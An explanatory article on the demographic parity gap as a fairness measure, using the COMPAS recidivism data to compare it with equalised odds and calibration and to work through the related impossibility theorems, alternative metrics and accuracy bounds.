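# The demographic parity gap as a measure of fairness: unequal base rates, rare labels and the COMPAS recidivism data

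## The demographic parity gap and the COMPAS data

The demographic parity gap measures how unevenly a predictive model's positive predictions fall on two groups. It is the absolute difference between the shares of each group that receive a positive prediction. If a bank's model approves 60 percent of the men who apply for a loan and 45 percent of the women, the gap is 0.15. Researchers in algorithmic fairness also call it the statistical parity difference, and they use it to audit finished models and sometimes as a constraint when training new ones.

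Much of that research uses records that the news organisation ProPublica collected from a single Florida county and published in 2016. The records concern COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores people under arrest on their risk of reoffending. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, called the records perhaps the most widely used dataset in the field.

The measure needs only a few terms. The *prediction*, written Ŷ, is the model's output as a yes or a no, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. The *label*, Y, is the recorded outcome that developers train the model to predict and later check it against. The *group*, A, is a characteristic such as sex or race, here with two values, 0 and 1. A group's *selection rate* is the share of its members who get a positive prediction. Its *base rate* is the share of its members who have a positive label, which is a fact about the data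 whatever model anyone runs on them. The gap is then

|P(Ŷ=1|A=0) − P(Ŷ=1|A=1)|

where P(Ŷ=1|A=0) is the selection rate of group 0, or in words the probability of a positive prediction for a member of that group. A gap of zero is demographic parity. Where there are more than two groups, the usual practice, which the online textbook chapter *Group Fairness Metrics* follows, is to report the largest difference between any two of them.

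The formula does not use the label Y, so the gap does not measure whether the predictions are correct. A perfect predictor flags exactly the people with positive labels, so its selection rate in each group equals that group's base rate. If the base rates differ, the predictor has a gap equal to their difference.

### Twenty people

The table below has ten people in each group. "Flagged" means that the model gave a positive prediction.

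| Group | Positive label, flagged | Positive label, not flagged | Negative label, flagged | Negative label, not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 5 |

The model flags six people in group 0 and three in group 1, so the selection rates are 0.6 and 0.3 and the gap is 0.3. Five people in group 0 and four in group 1 have a positive label, so a model that classified all twenty people correctly would still have a gap of 0.1.

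Other measures of fairness do use the labels. The *true positive rate* is the share of people with a positive label whom the model flags, which is 4 of 5 in group 0 and 2 of 4 in group 1. The *false positive rate* is the share of people with a negative label whom it flags, which is 2 of 5 in group 0 and 1 of 6 in group 1. *Equalised odds* requires both rates to be the same in the two groups, and in the table both differ. *Predictive parity* requires the share of flagged people who have a positive label to be the same in each group. The table satisfies it exactly, since that share is 4 of 6 in group 0 and 2 of 3 in group 1.

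*Calibration* applies to risk scores, not to yes-or-no predictions. Scores are calibrated if, among people with a score of r, a fraction r have the outcome, and they are calibrated within groups if this holds in each group separately. If the model gave everyone it flagged a score of two thirds, that score would be calibrated in both groups. But no single score for the people it did not flag could be calibrated in both groups, because 1 in 4 of them have a positive label in group 0 and 2 in 7 do in group 1.

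So the same twenty predictions pass one test and fail others. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2020), who catalogue these definitions in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, link the disagreement to whose point of view one takes. Equalised odds compares people who had the same outcome. They think this is closer to the view of the people being judged, since someone who will not reoffend wants the same chance of release as anyone else who will not. Predictive parity compares people who got the same decision, which is all the decision-maker can see at the time. Demographic parity compares everyone in one group with everyone in the other, without conditioning on outcome or decision.

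### The ratio and the four-fifths rule

Some authors report the disparity as a ratio, dividing the lower selection rate by the higher. The ratio in the table is 0.3/0.6, or 0.5, and parity would be 1. A disparity that looks small as a gap can look large as a ratio. Selection rates of 0.60 and 0.59 have a gap of 0.01, and so do rates of 0.02 and 0.01, but the ratios are 0.98 and 0.5.

The ratio, unlike the difference, has a benchmark. In 1971 the US Supreme Court held that an employer could break discrimination law by using a job requirement that looked neutral, if it excluded one race more than another and had no real bearing on the job. Lawyers call this disparate impact. Federal guidelines from 1978 provide a rule of thumb for detecting it. Enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact (US Equal Employment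 Opportunity Commission [EEOC], 2024). Under the same guidelines, smaller differences may count if they are both statistically and practically significant, and larger ones may not if they are based on small numbers or if special recruiting has made the pool of applicants unusual. The table's ratio of 0.5 is well below four-fifths, but with only ten people in each group, an agency would have good reason to disregard it.

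Computer scientists adopted the 80 percent threshold but mostly dropped its qualifications. In *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact*, Watkins, McKenna and Chen (2022) criticize the field for turning one part of a body of law into a standalone metric and building it into popular software. The manual for one such package, the Python library Fairlearn, supports their criticism. According to Fairlearn's *Common fairness metrics*, the rule has no validity outside US employment law, and even there a failed ratio is only initial evidence, because someone must still show that the practice caused the disparity.

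The rule's standing in employment law is now also uncertain. In June 2026 the US Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they contemplate liability for unequal effects alone, whatever the employer's likely intent. The EEOC's agenda projected a final rule rescinding parts of them for November 2026, according to the National Law Review. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposed rescission went to the White House for review. A researcher who calls a model fair because its ratio is 0.81 is relying on a convention that was never meant to certify fairness and that the government may soon drop.

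### Rare labels and unequal base rates

People discussing fairness data often use "imbalance" without specifying what is out of balance, and they confuse two things in particular. *Label imbalance* means that one label is much rarer than the other in the whole dataset. A *base-rate difference* means that positive labels are more common in one group than in the other. Two invented datasets, each with ten people per group, show that either can occur without the other.

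| Dataset | Positive labels in group 0 | Positive labels in group 1 | Positive labels overall | Base-rate difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare labels | 1 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 2 of 20 | 0 |
| Unequal groups | 8 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 10 of 20 | 0.6 |

Demographic parity conflicts with accuracy when base rates differ between groups, whether or not the labels are imbalanced. In the first dataset, negative labels outnumber positive ones nine to one, but a perfect predictor has no demographic parity gap. In the second, the labels split evenly and a perfect predictor has a gap of 0.6. The main problem with label imbalance is that it makes overall accuracy uninformative. A model that flags nobody in the first dataset is right about 18 people out of 20.

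Unequal group sizes do not affect the formula for the demographic parity gap, because each selection rate is a share of its own group. But if group 0 had a thousand members and group 1 had ten, the estimated rate for group 1 would be very noisy.

About 45 percent of defendants in the COMPAS file that most studies use have a positive label. The claim that the labels are extremely imbalanced is therefore wrong for that file, but black and white defendants in it do have different base rates.

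### Where the criterion came from

An early form of demographic parity in machine learning appears in *Building classifiers with independency constraints* (2009), a workshop paper by Calders, Kamiran and Pechenizkiy. They considered training data that contain an undesirable dependency, for instance between sex and the outcome, which a model trained directly on the data will carry over into its predictions. They offered two ways to find an accurate model whose predictions are independent of a given two-valued attribute. For yes-or-no predictions, independence from the group means equal selection rates, which is demographic parity. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues discussed it in 2012 as statistical parity, but were not satisfied with it. Fairlearn's manual also lists independence, group fairness and even disparate impact as synonyms.

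The demographic parity gap is appealing partly because an auditor can compute it from predictions and group memberships, without outcome labels. (The sample code in *Group Fairness Metrics* passes labels to the software, but according to a comment in the code, the software ignores them.) This is useful in criminal justice, because a court that keeps a defendant in jail never learns whether that person would have offended if released. Nobody can therefore compute an error rate over all defendants, but anyone with access to the records can count how many people in each group the court detained.

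Mitchell and colleagues give further reasons. Sometimes one decision is better for the person whatever the truth about them, as release is better than detention, so the distribution of decisions matters in its own right. Sometimes the labels exist but are wrong, and are less accurate for one group than for the other. Someone who believes that measurement error explains the whole recorded difference between two groups has a straightforward reason to ask for equal selection rates. Someone may also accept the records as accurate and still think the difference they show is an injustice that a model should not pass on.

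*Measuring Group Fairness*, a tutorial that works through the COMPAS data, summarizes the last two positions as the beliefs that everybody is equal and that everybody should be. A person who holds neither belief about the outcome in question has little reason to treat a gap as a fault in the model, and Fairlearn acknowledges that the measure may then provide no useful information about fairness.

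### COMPAS and the Broward County files

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a private company since renamed Equivant, developed it. ProPublica reported in its 2016 story "Machine Bias" that the scores come from 137 questions. Defendants answer some of them, and staff fill in others from criminal records. Northpointe gave the reporters an outline of its formula, which includes factors such as education and whether the defendant has a job, but kept the calculation secret.

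Each defendant in the pretrial records had at least three scores from 1 to 10, for the risk of recidivism (committing a new offence), the risk of violence and the risk of failing to appear in court. Northpointe labels scores of 1 to 4 "low", 5 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 10 "high". To assign the scores, the company ranks the raw scores of a reference group, separately for men and women, and divides the ranking into ten equal parts. A 7 means that a man's raw score falls in the seventh tenth of the male reference group, not that he has a 70 percent chance of a new arrest. To test calibration on these scores, one therefore has to check whether people with a 7 reoffend equally often in each group, rather than whether 70 percent of them reoffend.

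The formula needs a yes-or-no prediction, so someone has to choose a cut-off for the ten-point score. ProPublica counted every score of 5 or more as a positive prediction, "higher risk". It based this on a remark in Northpointe's guide for practitioners that medium and high scores attract more interest from supervision agencies than low ones. The choice is defensible, but a cut-off of 8 would give different selection rates and a different gap.

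ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how the reporters assembled the data. Through a public records request to the Broward County Sheriff's Office in Florida, they obtained the scores of all 18,610 people assessed in 2013 and 2014. Broward used COMPAS mainly to decide whether to release or detain people before trial, so the reporters dropped assessments from other stages, such as parole, which left 11,757 people. They then downloaded around 80,000 criminal records, going up to 1 April 2016, from the county clerk's website and matched them to the scores by name and date of birth. In a random check of 400 cases, 3.75 percent of the matches were wrong. The reporters used jail and prison records to work out how long each person had been free to offend.

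The recidivism label is positive if a defendant was arrested again within two years of the COMPAS screening. Traffic tickets, some municipal violations, arrests for missing a court date and charges for crimes that predated the screening did not count. The label therefore records an encounter with the police and the courts, and a defendant whose only new crime went unreported has a negative label.

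The two most important published files are the *general file* and the *violent file*. The general file records any new offence within two years. According to the case study *Predicting Crime*, it has 7,214 rows, one per defendant, and 53 columns, including age, sex, race, the number of prior charges and the COMPAS score. The violent file counts only offences that the FBI defines as violent: murder, manslaughter, forcible rape, robbery and aggravated assault. Barenstein found that both files include some reoffenders whom ProPublica's own two-year rule should have excluded.

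Some studies report a total of 6,172 defendants. This is the number left in the general file after ProPublica, for some analyses, dropped defendants for whom it could find no charge within 30 days of the screening. The sheriff's office had classified 3,175 of them as black, 2,103 as white, 509 as Hispanic, 343 as "other", 31 as Asian and 11 as Native American. In a group of 11, one changed prediction moves the selection rate by about nine percentage points, which is a good reason to compare only black and white defendants, as many studies do.

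### A positive prediction as a burden

Explanations of demographic parity nearly always use examples where a positive prediction leads to something people want. Fairlearn uses job interviews, and other authors use loans or university places. In COMPAS, a positive prediction counts against the defendant. It tells a judge who is deciding whether to release the defendant that they are "higher risk", although the judge may disregard it. The notation doesn't show this difference, since Mitchell and colleagues write a decision of 1 both for granting a loan and for detaining a defendant.

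The demographic parity gap is the same whether it is calculated from the people a tool flags or the people it leaves unflagged. If a tool flags 60 percent of one group and 30 percent of another, it leaves 40 and 70 percent unflagged, and the difference is 0.3 in both cases. The ratio of the lower rate to the higher is 0.5 for being flagged but 0.57 for not being flagged. A four-fifths test on COMPAS can therefore give different results depending on which outcome the analyst calls "selection". Under the employment guidelines, which cover hiring and promotion, that would be the favourable outcome, which here is not being flagged.

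The larger change is in which type of error harms the person being assessed. A bank makes a false negative when it refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid it, whereas COMPAS makes a false positive when it marks as higher risk someone who would not have reoffended. ProPublica's case against the tool centred on the unequal rates of these false positives among black and white defendants.

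## Counterexamples and proofs: what a zero gap leaves unmeasured

An employer can hire carefully from one group and carelessly from another and still have a demographic parity gap of zero. The objection goes back to *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011), which describes a "self-fulfilling prophecy" in which a firm deliberately picks unqualified members of a group so that their poor results will seem to justify discriminating against the group later. The paper also mentions a milder variant, in which firms interview enough minority candidates to satisfy auditors but take less trouble to invite the strongest ones.

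Later examples use random selection instead of malice. One example in *This Thing Called Fairness* (2019) is a rule that draws a number from 1 to 10 for each woman and rejects her if it is 9 or 10. *A Framework for Fairer Machine Learning in Organizations* (2020) describes a company that screens men rigorously and hires 35 percent of them, then hires 35 percent of the women indiscriminately. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply to this company, and 40 in each group could do the job well. The results might look like this.

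| Group | Qualified, hired | Qualified, rejected | Unqualified, hired | Unqualified, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 32 | 8 | 3 | 57 |
| Women | 14 | 26 | 21 | 39 |

The company hires 35 people from each group, so the gap is zero. But a qualified man has an 80 percent chance of being hired, while a qualified woman has a 35 percent chance, the same as an unqualified woman, because nobody read the women's applications. A year later, 32 of the 35 men are doing well and only 14 of the 35 women are. A manager who doesn't know how the company chose them could easily conclude that women are worse at the job.

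The two groups have the same base rate here, so the trick does not depend on unequal base rates. An auditor could not detect it from the selection rates alone, but one who knew which applicants were qualified would see it immediately in the true positive rates. According to *Machine learning fairness notions* (2020), people can game several fairness criteria this way, but demographic parity is particularly easy to game.

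Hardt, Price and Srebro make the same complaint in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), where they proposed equalised odds as an alternative. (They also object that parity costs accuracy, which is a separate argument.)

Dwork and colleagues give two more counterexamples. In one, the most talented students from a minority culture go into engineering, while those from the majority go into finance. An employer that doesn't know this and recruits only from finance can select equal shares of both groups and still miss the minority's best people. In the other, an advertiser shows an advert to equal shares of two groups, but chooses people who are likely to want the product from the first group and people who are very unlikely to want it from the second. Almost all the customers then come from the first group.

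Their own proposal compares individuals. Someone, perhaps a regulator, assigns every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1 that measures how much they differ for the purpose of the task. Two people's chances of a positive decision may not differ by more than the distance between them. The company above breaks this rule because equally qualified men and women have chances of 80 and 35 percent.

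The rule produces demographic parity only if the groups are already similar. The largest gap it allows equals the *earthmover distance* between the groups, which is roughly the average distance the members of one group would have to move for it to match the other. If the groups are far apart, requiring parity as well leaves only trivial options, such as giving everybody the same chance. Dwork and colleagues admit that finding the distance is among the most challenging aspects of their framework.

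### Selection rates and equalised odds

A little algebra shows how the trick works. Write p for a group's base rate, TPR for its true positive rate and FPR for its false positive rate. A share p of the group has a positive label, and the model flags a fraction TPR of them. The remaining 1 − p have a negative label, and it flags a fraction FPR of those. So

selection rate = TPR·p + FPR·(1 − p)

The rate of positive predictions is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.05 × 0.6 for the men and 0.35 × 0.4 + 0.35 × 0.6 for the women, and both equal 0.35. Demographic parity constrains only this total, which a model can reach for both groups with very different error rates.

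Now suppose that the model satisfies equalised odds, so that both groups have the same TPR and the same FPR. Subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's leaves

gap = |TPR − FPR| × |p₀ − p₁|

The gap can therefore be zero only if the base rates are equal or TPR equals FPR. In the second case, the model flags people with positive and negative labels at the same rate, so it does no better than flagging people at random.

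In the COMPAS set of 6,150 defendants used in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), 51 percent of the black defendants and 39 percent of the white ones have a positive label. With those base rates, a model with a TPR of 0.7 and an FPR of 0.3 in both groups would have a gap of (0.7 − 0.3) × (0.51 − 0.39), or about 0.05. A perfect model would have a gap of 0.12, so under equalised odds a better model has a larger gap.

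The formula also implies that under equalised odds the gap cannot exceed the base-rate difference, because TPR and FPR cannot differ by more than 1. An auditor who finds a larger gap therefore knows that the tool's error rates differ between the groups. In the previous section's example of twenty people, the gap is 0.3 and the base-rate difference is only 0.1.

Bargh, Choenni and ter Braak (2026) derive the same equation in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. Their example is an imaginary bank that preselects mortgage applications for closer review. The applicants are 6,000 experienced workers, of whom 2,000 would repay on time (a base rate of 0.33), and 2,000 young workers, of whom 200 would repay on time (a base rate of 0.1). The table shows four ways the bank's model could behave.

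| Case | FPR, experienced | FPR, young | TPR, experienced | TPR, young | Selection rate, experienced | Selection rate, young |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.34 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.35 |

Case B has equalised odds and a gap of 0.09. Cases C and D have no gap, but in C the bank wrongly preselects young workers more often, and in D it misses more of the experienced workers who would repay. Only case A has both equalised odds and no gap, but there the bank selects no better than chance and turns away 1,400 of the 2,000 experienced workers who would have repaid.

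They also prove the result from the other direction, using a graph. If the selection rate is fixed at q, the possible pairs of FPR and TPR for a group with base rate p lie on the straight line TPR = (1 − 1/p)·FPR + q/p. Groups with different base rates have lines with different slopes, which cross only where TPR and FPR both equal q, a point on the diagonal that represents random classifiers.

Bargh and colleagues credit an earlier paper with a similar mathematical result. Their more original contribution concerns a framework from the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which asks whether the people a profiling system selects for investigation mirror the population. They prove that this test is equivalent to demographic parity, and point out that the framework does not explicitly mention error rates. An investigator therefore can't tell from selection rates alone whether error rates are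 equal. Their advice to check for a base-rate difference before interpreting selection rates, even if the investigator can only estimate it, seems right. They also conclude that anyone who needs both demographic parity and equal error rates must select at random when base rates differ, but this is better read as a reason to give up one of the criteria.

### Calibration

Demographic parity conflicts with calibration too, although here the conflict is over scores and not yes-or-no predictions. In *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, Elzayn and Goldin (2026) give an equation from which one can work out how large the conflict is. Let Z be a risk score between 0 and 1, and let G be the group, again 0 or 1. They assume that the score is *globally calibrated*, which means that among all the people with a score of z, both groups taken together, a fraction z have a positive label. Then

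Cov(Y,G) = δ_C + Cov(Z,G)

Cov is covariance, which measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. Because G takes only two values, each covariance with G is the difference between the two group averages multiplied by g(1 − g), where g is the share of people in group 1. So Cov(Y,G) is the difference in base rates times g(1 − g). Cov(Z,G) is the difference in average scores times g(1 − g), so it is zero if the average scores are equal.

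The remaining term, δ_C, measures miscalibration between the groups. At each score, the difference is the share of group 1 with a positive label minus the share of group 0 with one. δ_C is the weighted sum of these differences, with more weight on scores that many people have and that both groups have in similar numbers.

The proof splits the covariance between label and group into a part within scores, which is δ_C, and a part between scores. The part between scores depends on the average label at each score. Global calibration makes that average equal to the score, so this part is Cov(Z,G).

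If the scores are independent of group, Cov(Z,G) is zero, so δ_C accounts for all of Cov(Y,G). The groups are also mixed in the same proportion at every score, so the constant cancels. People with the same score but from different groups therefore differ in their rate of positive labels, on average, by the full base-rate difference.

For example, suppose two groups of equal size have the COMPAS base rates of 0.51 and 0.39, and half of each group gets a score of 0.25 and the other half 0.65. The reoffending rates in this table are invented, but they are consistent with those base rates and with global calibration.

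| Score | Black defendants who reoffend | White defendants who reoffend | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The scores are correct for the two groups combined but wrong for each group separately. The difference is 0.12 at both scores. A judge who cared only about reoffending would have a reason to treat a black defendant with a score of 0.25 as a higher risk than a white defendant with the same score, even though the scores are independent of race.

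By the same equation, if a score is calibrated within both groups, δ_C is zero and the average scores differ by exactly the base-rate difference. But this doesn't determine the gap at any particular cut-off. For example, half of each group could score above 0.5, with the same average in both groups, while the other half averages 0.4 in one group and 0.2 in the other. The score could be calibrated in both groups and still have a zero gap at 0.5.

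### Two theorems about other criteria

The best-known impossibility results in this field come from Chouldechova and from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*. Both concern conflicts between calibration or predictive parity and equal error rates, though they are commonly misread as theorems about demographic parity.

Chouldechova's result is about yes-or-no predictions. Write PPV for the share of flagged people who have a positive label, and FNR for the share of people with a positive label whom the model misses, which is 1 − TPR. In any group,

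FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If a tool satisfies predictive parity, so that PPV is the same in both groups, but the base rate p differs, then FPR and FNR cannot both be the same. This assumes that some of the people flagged have positive labels and some do not. If a model never flagged anyone wrongly, both error rates could be the same across groups. Northpointe had answered ProPublica's complaint about error rates by saying that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity. Because the base rates differed, any tool that satisfied predictive parity was bound to fail ProPublica's test of equal error rates.

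Chouldechova defines demographic parity but calls it "a difficult criterion to motivate" for predicting recidivism and does not analyze it further. Demographic parity is compatible with predictive parity even when base rates differ. Suppose 51 of 100 defendants reoffend in one group and 39 of 100 in the other, and a tool flags 30 people in each group, 20 of whom reoffend. Both groups have a selection rate of 30% and a PPV of two thirds. Among the 70 people in each group whom the tool did not flag, 31 reoffend in the first group and 19 in the second.

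Kleinberg and colleagues consider three conditions on a score. The score must be calibrated within each group, people with a positive label must have the same average score in both groups, and so must people with a negative label. They call the last two conditions *balance* for the positive and the negative class, which are the counterparts of equal error rates. They prove that a score can meet all three conditions only if the base rates are equal or the data allow perfect prediction.

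The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people with a negative label and y the average score of people with a positive label. Balance makes x and y the same in both groups, so a group with base rate p has an average score of (1 − p)x + py. Calibration requires that average to equal p, which gives one equation for each group:

(1 − p₀)x + p₀y = p₀

(1 − p₁)x + p₁y = p₁

If p₀ and p₁ differ, the only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, which is perfect prediction. A second theorem is that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if the base rates are close to equal or the prediction is close to perfect.

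Under the two balance conditions, the groups' average scores differ by (y − x) times the difference in their base rates. If the base rates differ, calibration requires y − x to be 1. Demographic parity, taken as equal average scores, requires it to be 0, which means that people with and without the predicted outcome get the same average score. A perfect predictor meets every condition in the theorem but violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ.

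Kleinberg and colleagues stated early on that their balance conditions differ from statistical parity. After the main proof, they added that when base rates differ, parity conflicts with calibration and also with the two balance conditions together. The second claim needs correction, because a score that is the same for everyone satisfies parity and both balance conditions whatever the base rates, as a lottery does in case A.

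### How much unfairness is left to share out

The theorem leaves open how badly a realistic model has to violate the three conditions. Elzayn and Goldin's full identity answers this for any globally calibrated score with a yes-or-no outcome:

δ_B + δ_C = MSE × [P(G=1|Y=1) − P(G=1|Y=0)]

On the left, δ_C is the miscalibration term from before, and the new term, δ_B, measures imbalance. δ_B is a weighted sum of two differences in average score between the groups, one among people with a positive label and one among people with a negative label. The weights depend on how common each label is and how mixed the groups are within it. On the right, MSE is the mean squared error of the score, which is zero for a perfect predictor. The bracket is the fraction of people with positive labels who belong to group 1, minus the same fraction for people with negative labels. It is zero when base rates are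 equal.

Elzayn and Goldin call the right-hand side the "total unfairness budget". If a developer changes a model without changing its MSE, the budget stays the same, so reducing either miscalibration or imbalance increases the other by the same amount. If the change makes the model less accurate, total unfairness increases. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem follows, since both terms on the left can be zero only if the budget is zero.

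However, the terms can have opposite signs and cancel. In the invented table above, with black defendants as group 1, the MSE is 0.2075 and the bracket is about 0.121, so the budget is about 0.025. But δ_C alone is 0.030, which is more than the budget. The remaining −0.005 is δ_B, which is negative because black defendants have slightly lower scores on average than others with the same outcome. Elzayn and Goldin do not claim that unfairness in one direction makes up for unfairness in the other, and a regulator might well prefer to add up the absolute values.

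They tested the identity on COMPAS and three other standard datasets. They trained their own models to predict two-year recidivism instead of using Northpointe's scores, left race out of the inputs, and adjusted the scores to be globally calibrated. In the first experiment, they trained four kinds of model, from logistic regression to gradient boosting, on increasing amounts of the available information. As the models became more accurate, total unfairness fell and stayed close to the value the identity predicts. Since the identity is a theorem, this mainly confirms that it still holds closely when estimated from a limited sample.

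The second experiment is more informative, because the identity doesn't determine how a fairness method will affect accuracy. The researchers applied methods from two software libraries, Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360, including one that trains a model towards demographic parity. Methods that reduced either miscalibration or imbalance tended to increase the other and make the model less accurate, so the budget grew. They then trained a logistic regression with a penalty for imbalance among people who reoffended. On COMPAS, a stronger penalty reversed the sign of the imbalance among people who did not reoffend. They report these results mostly in graphs, so it is hard to tell how large the effects were.

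Elzayn and Goldin conclude that accuracy and fairness are complements. That holds for the kinds of unfairness in their budget, which do not include demographic parity. A model that predicts perfectly reduces the budget to zero but still has a demographic parity gap of 0.12 in the COMPAS data. Their version of the identity for yes-or-no predictions has terms for differences in PPV, TPR and FPR and for the rate of positive labels among people the model did not flag, but none for the difference in selection rates. They acknowledge that other constraints would govern fairness measures outside their identity.

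### The choice of cut-off

A developer can also get a gap of zero by luck, or by choosing the score cut-off. For this reason, Han, Jiang and colleagues propose replacing the gap, which they call ΔDP, in their paper *Retiring ΔDP* (2023). They trained models on US census survey data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. One model had a gap of almost zero, although the plots of its scores for men and women had plainly different shapes.

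Their smallest example has four people. Two in group 0 have scores of 0.35 and 0.55, and two in group 1 have scores of 0.45 and 0.65. With a cut-off of 0.5, the model flags one person in each group and the gap is zero. With a cut-off of 0.6, it flags nobody in group 0 and one of the two people in group 1, so the gap is 0.5. (The paper prints 0.67, but that doesn't match its own numbers.)

A zero gap at one cut-off does not guarantee a zero gap at another, which matters if the cut-off is likely to move. A university with more places one year will admit people with lower scores, and Northpointe's labels for COMPAS use two cut-offs, one for "medium" and one for "high".

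Comparing the groups' average scores, as some researchers do to avoid cut-offs, can also mislead. In another of Han and colleagues' examples, group 0 has four people with scores of 0.4 and one with 0.9, and all six people in group 1 have scores of 0.5. Both averages are 0.5, but flagging everyone with a score of at least 0.5 would flag one person in five in group 0 and everyone in group 1, a gap of 0.8.

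Han and colleagues propose two replacements, both of which compare the whole distribution of scores. *ABCC* is the area between the cumulative distribution curves:

ABCC = ∫ |F₀(x) − F₁(x)| dx, for x from 0 to 1

Here F₀(x) is the share of group 0 with a score of x or less. The difference between the curves at x is the demographic parity gap when the cut-off is x, so ABCC is the average gap over all cut-offs. For the four people, ABCC is 0.1, because the gap is 0.5 over a fifth of the range and zero elsewhere.

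*ABPC* is the area between the density curves, which show how common each score is in each group:

ABPC = ∫ |f₀(x) − f₁(x)| dx, for x from 0 to 1

ABPC runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 2, when the groups have no scores in common. It does not measure how far apart the scores are. If men's scores all lay just below 0.5 and women's just above it, ABPC would be 2 and ABCC close to 0. But stretching or squeezing the scale of the scores changes ABCC and not ABPC. ABPC is also harder to estimate, because the analyst has to fit smooth curves to a limited number of scores.

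Chouldechova's paper gives a total variation distance of 24.5 percent between the COMPAS score distributions of black and white defendants. This distance is half of ABPC, so ABPC would be 0.49. It is also the upper limit on the gap, so no cut-off on the ten-point scale can produce a gap above 0.245.

When Han and colleagues re-examined existing methods for making models fairer, the methods usually looked worse by the new measures. They trained a neural network on a census dataset about employment, with a penalty on the difference between men's and women's average scores. The gap fell by 81 percent, from 5.5 to 1.0 percentage points, but ABCC fell by only 54 percent, from 0.071 to 0.033.

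The two replacements can also give conflicting results. On the Adult income dataset, a network trained against an adversary (a second network that tries to guess each person's sex from the scores) had an ABCC of 0.006, which is almost perfect. Its ABPC was 0.88, not much better than an ordinary network's 0.99, and varied enormously between runs. This may be because training squeezed the scores into narrow bands that were close together but did not overlap. ABCC is probably more useful for judging how selection rates would differ in practice, though it gives cut-offs that nobody would choose the same weight as any others.

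ABCC and ABPC don't use the labels, so neither would detect the careless employer. If the company scored the men properly and gave each woman the score of a man picked at random, both measures would be close to zero with enough applicants. The gap would also be negligible at every cut-off, even though no woman's score would depend on her own application.

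## Proofs about accuracy: what parity costs when base rates differ

Hardt, Price and Srebro's other objection to demographic parity was that it reduces accuracy. The simplest case is a perfect predictor, which flags exactly the people with positive labels. Its gap equals the difference in base rates, so requiring a gap of zero rules it out whenever base rates differ.

A model whose demographic parity gap equals the base-rate difference is not necessarily accurate. Suppose 50 of 100 people in one group and 35 of 100 in another have a positive label, and a tool flags 50 people in the first group and 35 in the second at random. Its gap is 0.15, the same as a perfect predictor's, but on average it classifies only about 52 percent of the 200 people correctly.

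### Zhao and Gordon's bound

Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, used only arithmetic to prove a result that covers imperfect models. If a model satisfies demographic parity, its error rates on the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' base rates.

Take one group with base rate p and selection rate s. Let f be the share of the group that the model flags wrongly, and m the share with a positive label that it misses. The model flags everyone with a positive label except those it misses, plus those it flags wrongly, so

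s = p + f − m

The group's error rate E is f + m. The distance between s and p is |f − m|, which cannot be more than f + m, so

|s − p| ≤ E

In the first section's table of twenty people, for example, group 0 has a base rate of 0.5, and the model wrongly flags 0.2 of the group and misses 0.1. The group's selection rate is therefore 0.6, which is 0.1 above the base rate, and its error rate is 0.3.

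Now suppose that both groups have the same selection rate s. The distance from p₀ to p₁ cannot be longer than a route that goes through s:

|p₀ − p₁| ≤ |p₀ − s| + |s − p₁|

By the previous step, the first term on the right is at most E₀ and the second is at most E₁. Therefore

E₀ + E₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁|

Since the two groups' error rates add up to at least the difference in base rates, at least one group must have an error rate of at least half that difference.

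If the selection rates are only close to each other, the route from p₀ to p₁ has a third leg, from s₀ to s₁, whose length is the gap. The same reasoning then gives

E₀ + E₁ ≥ |p₀ − p₁| − gap

Each point of gap that a developer allows lowers the minimum by a point, until it reaches zero when the gap equals the base-rate difference. Past that point the formula gives a negative number, which is no constraint. But a gap larger than the base-rate difference also requires errors. The same argument, applied from s₀ to s₁ through the base rates, shows that the errors must add up to at least the gap minus the base-rate difference.

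The proof makes no assumption about how the model works or what information it has, so better data or a better algorithm cannot reduce the error below the bound. Equalised odds imposes no such minimum error, since a perfect predictor satisfies it.

### The bound on the COMPAS data

*Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (Zhao, Coston and colleagues, 2019) gives base rates for the COMPAS data of 0.400 for white defendants and 0.529 for black defendants. Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between these base rates, 0.129, so at least one group's error rate must be 0.0645 or higher. The dataset has 6,172 people, of whom 51.4 percent are black and only 2,103 are white, so the paper's "white" group must be everyone who is not black.

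Someone who knew every outcome in advance could reach this minimum by flagging all the reoffenders in the first group, who make up 40 percent of it, and flagging 40 percent of the black defendants, choosing only people who will reoffend. They would make no mistakes in the first group, but the reoffenders they missed would make up 12.9 percent of all the black defendants.

Models trained on the COMPAS data are wrong about a third of the time in each group, so even without parity their error rates add up to about 0.67, five times the minimum. The bound is therefore compatible with parity leaving their accuracy unchanged, and also with parity reducing it a great deal. It limits how accurate a model with parity can be, but it doesn't show how imposing parity would change an ordinary model's accuracy, which is what a court or a developer would want to know.

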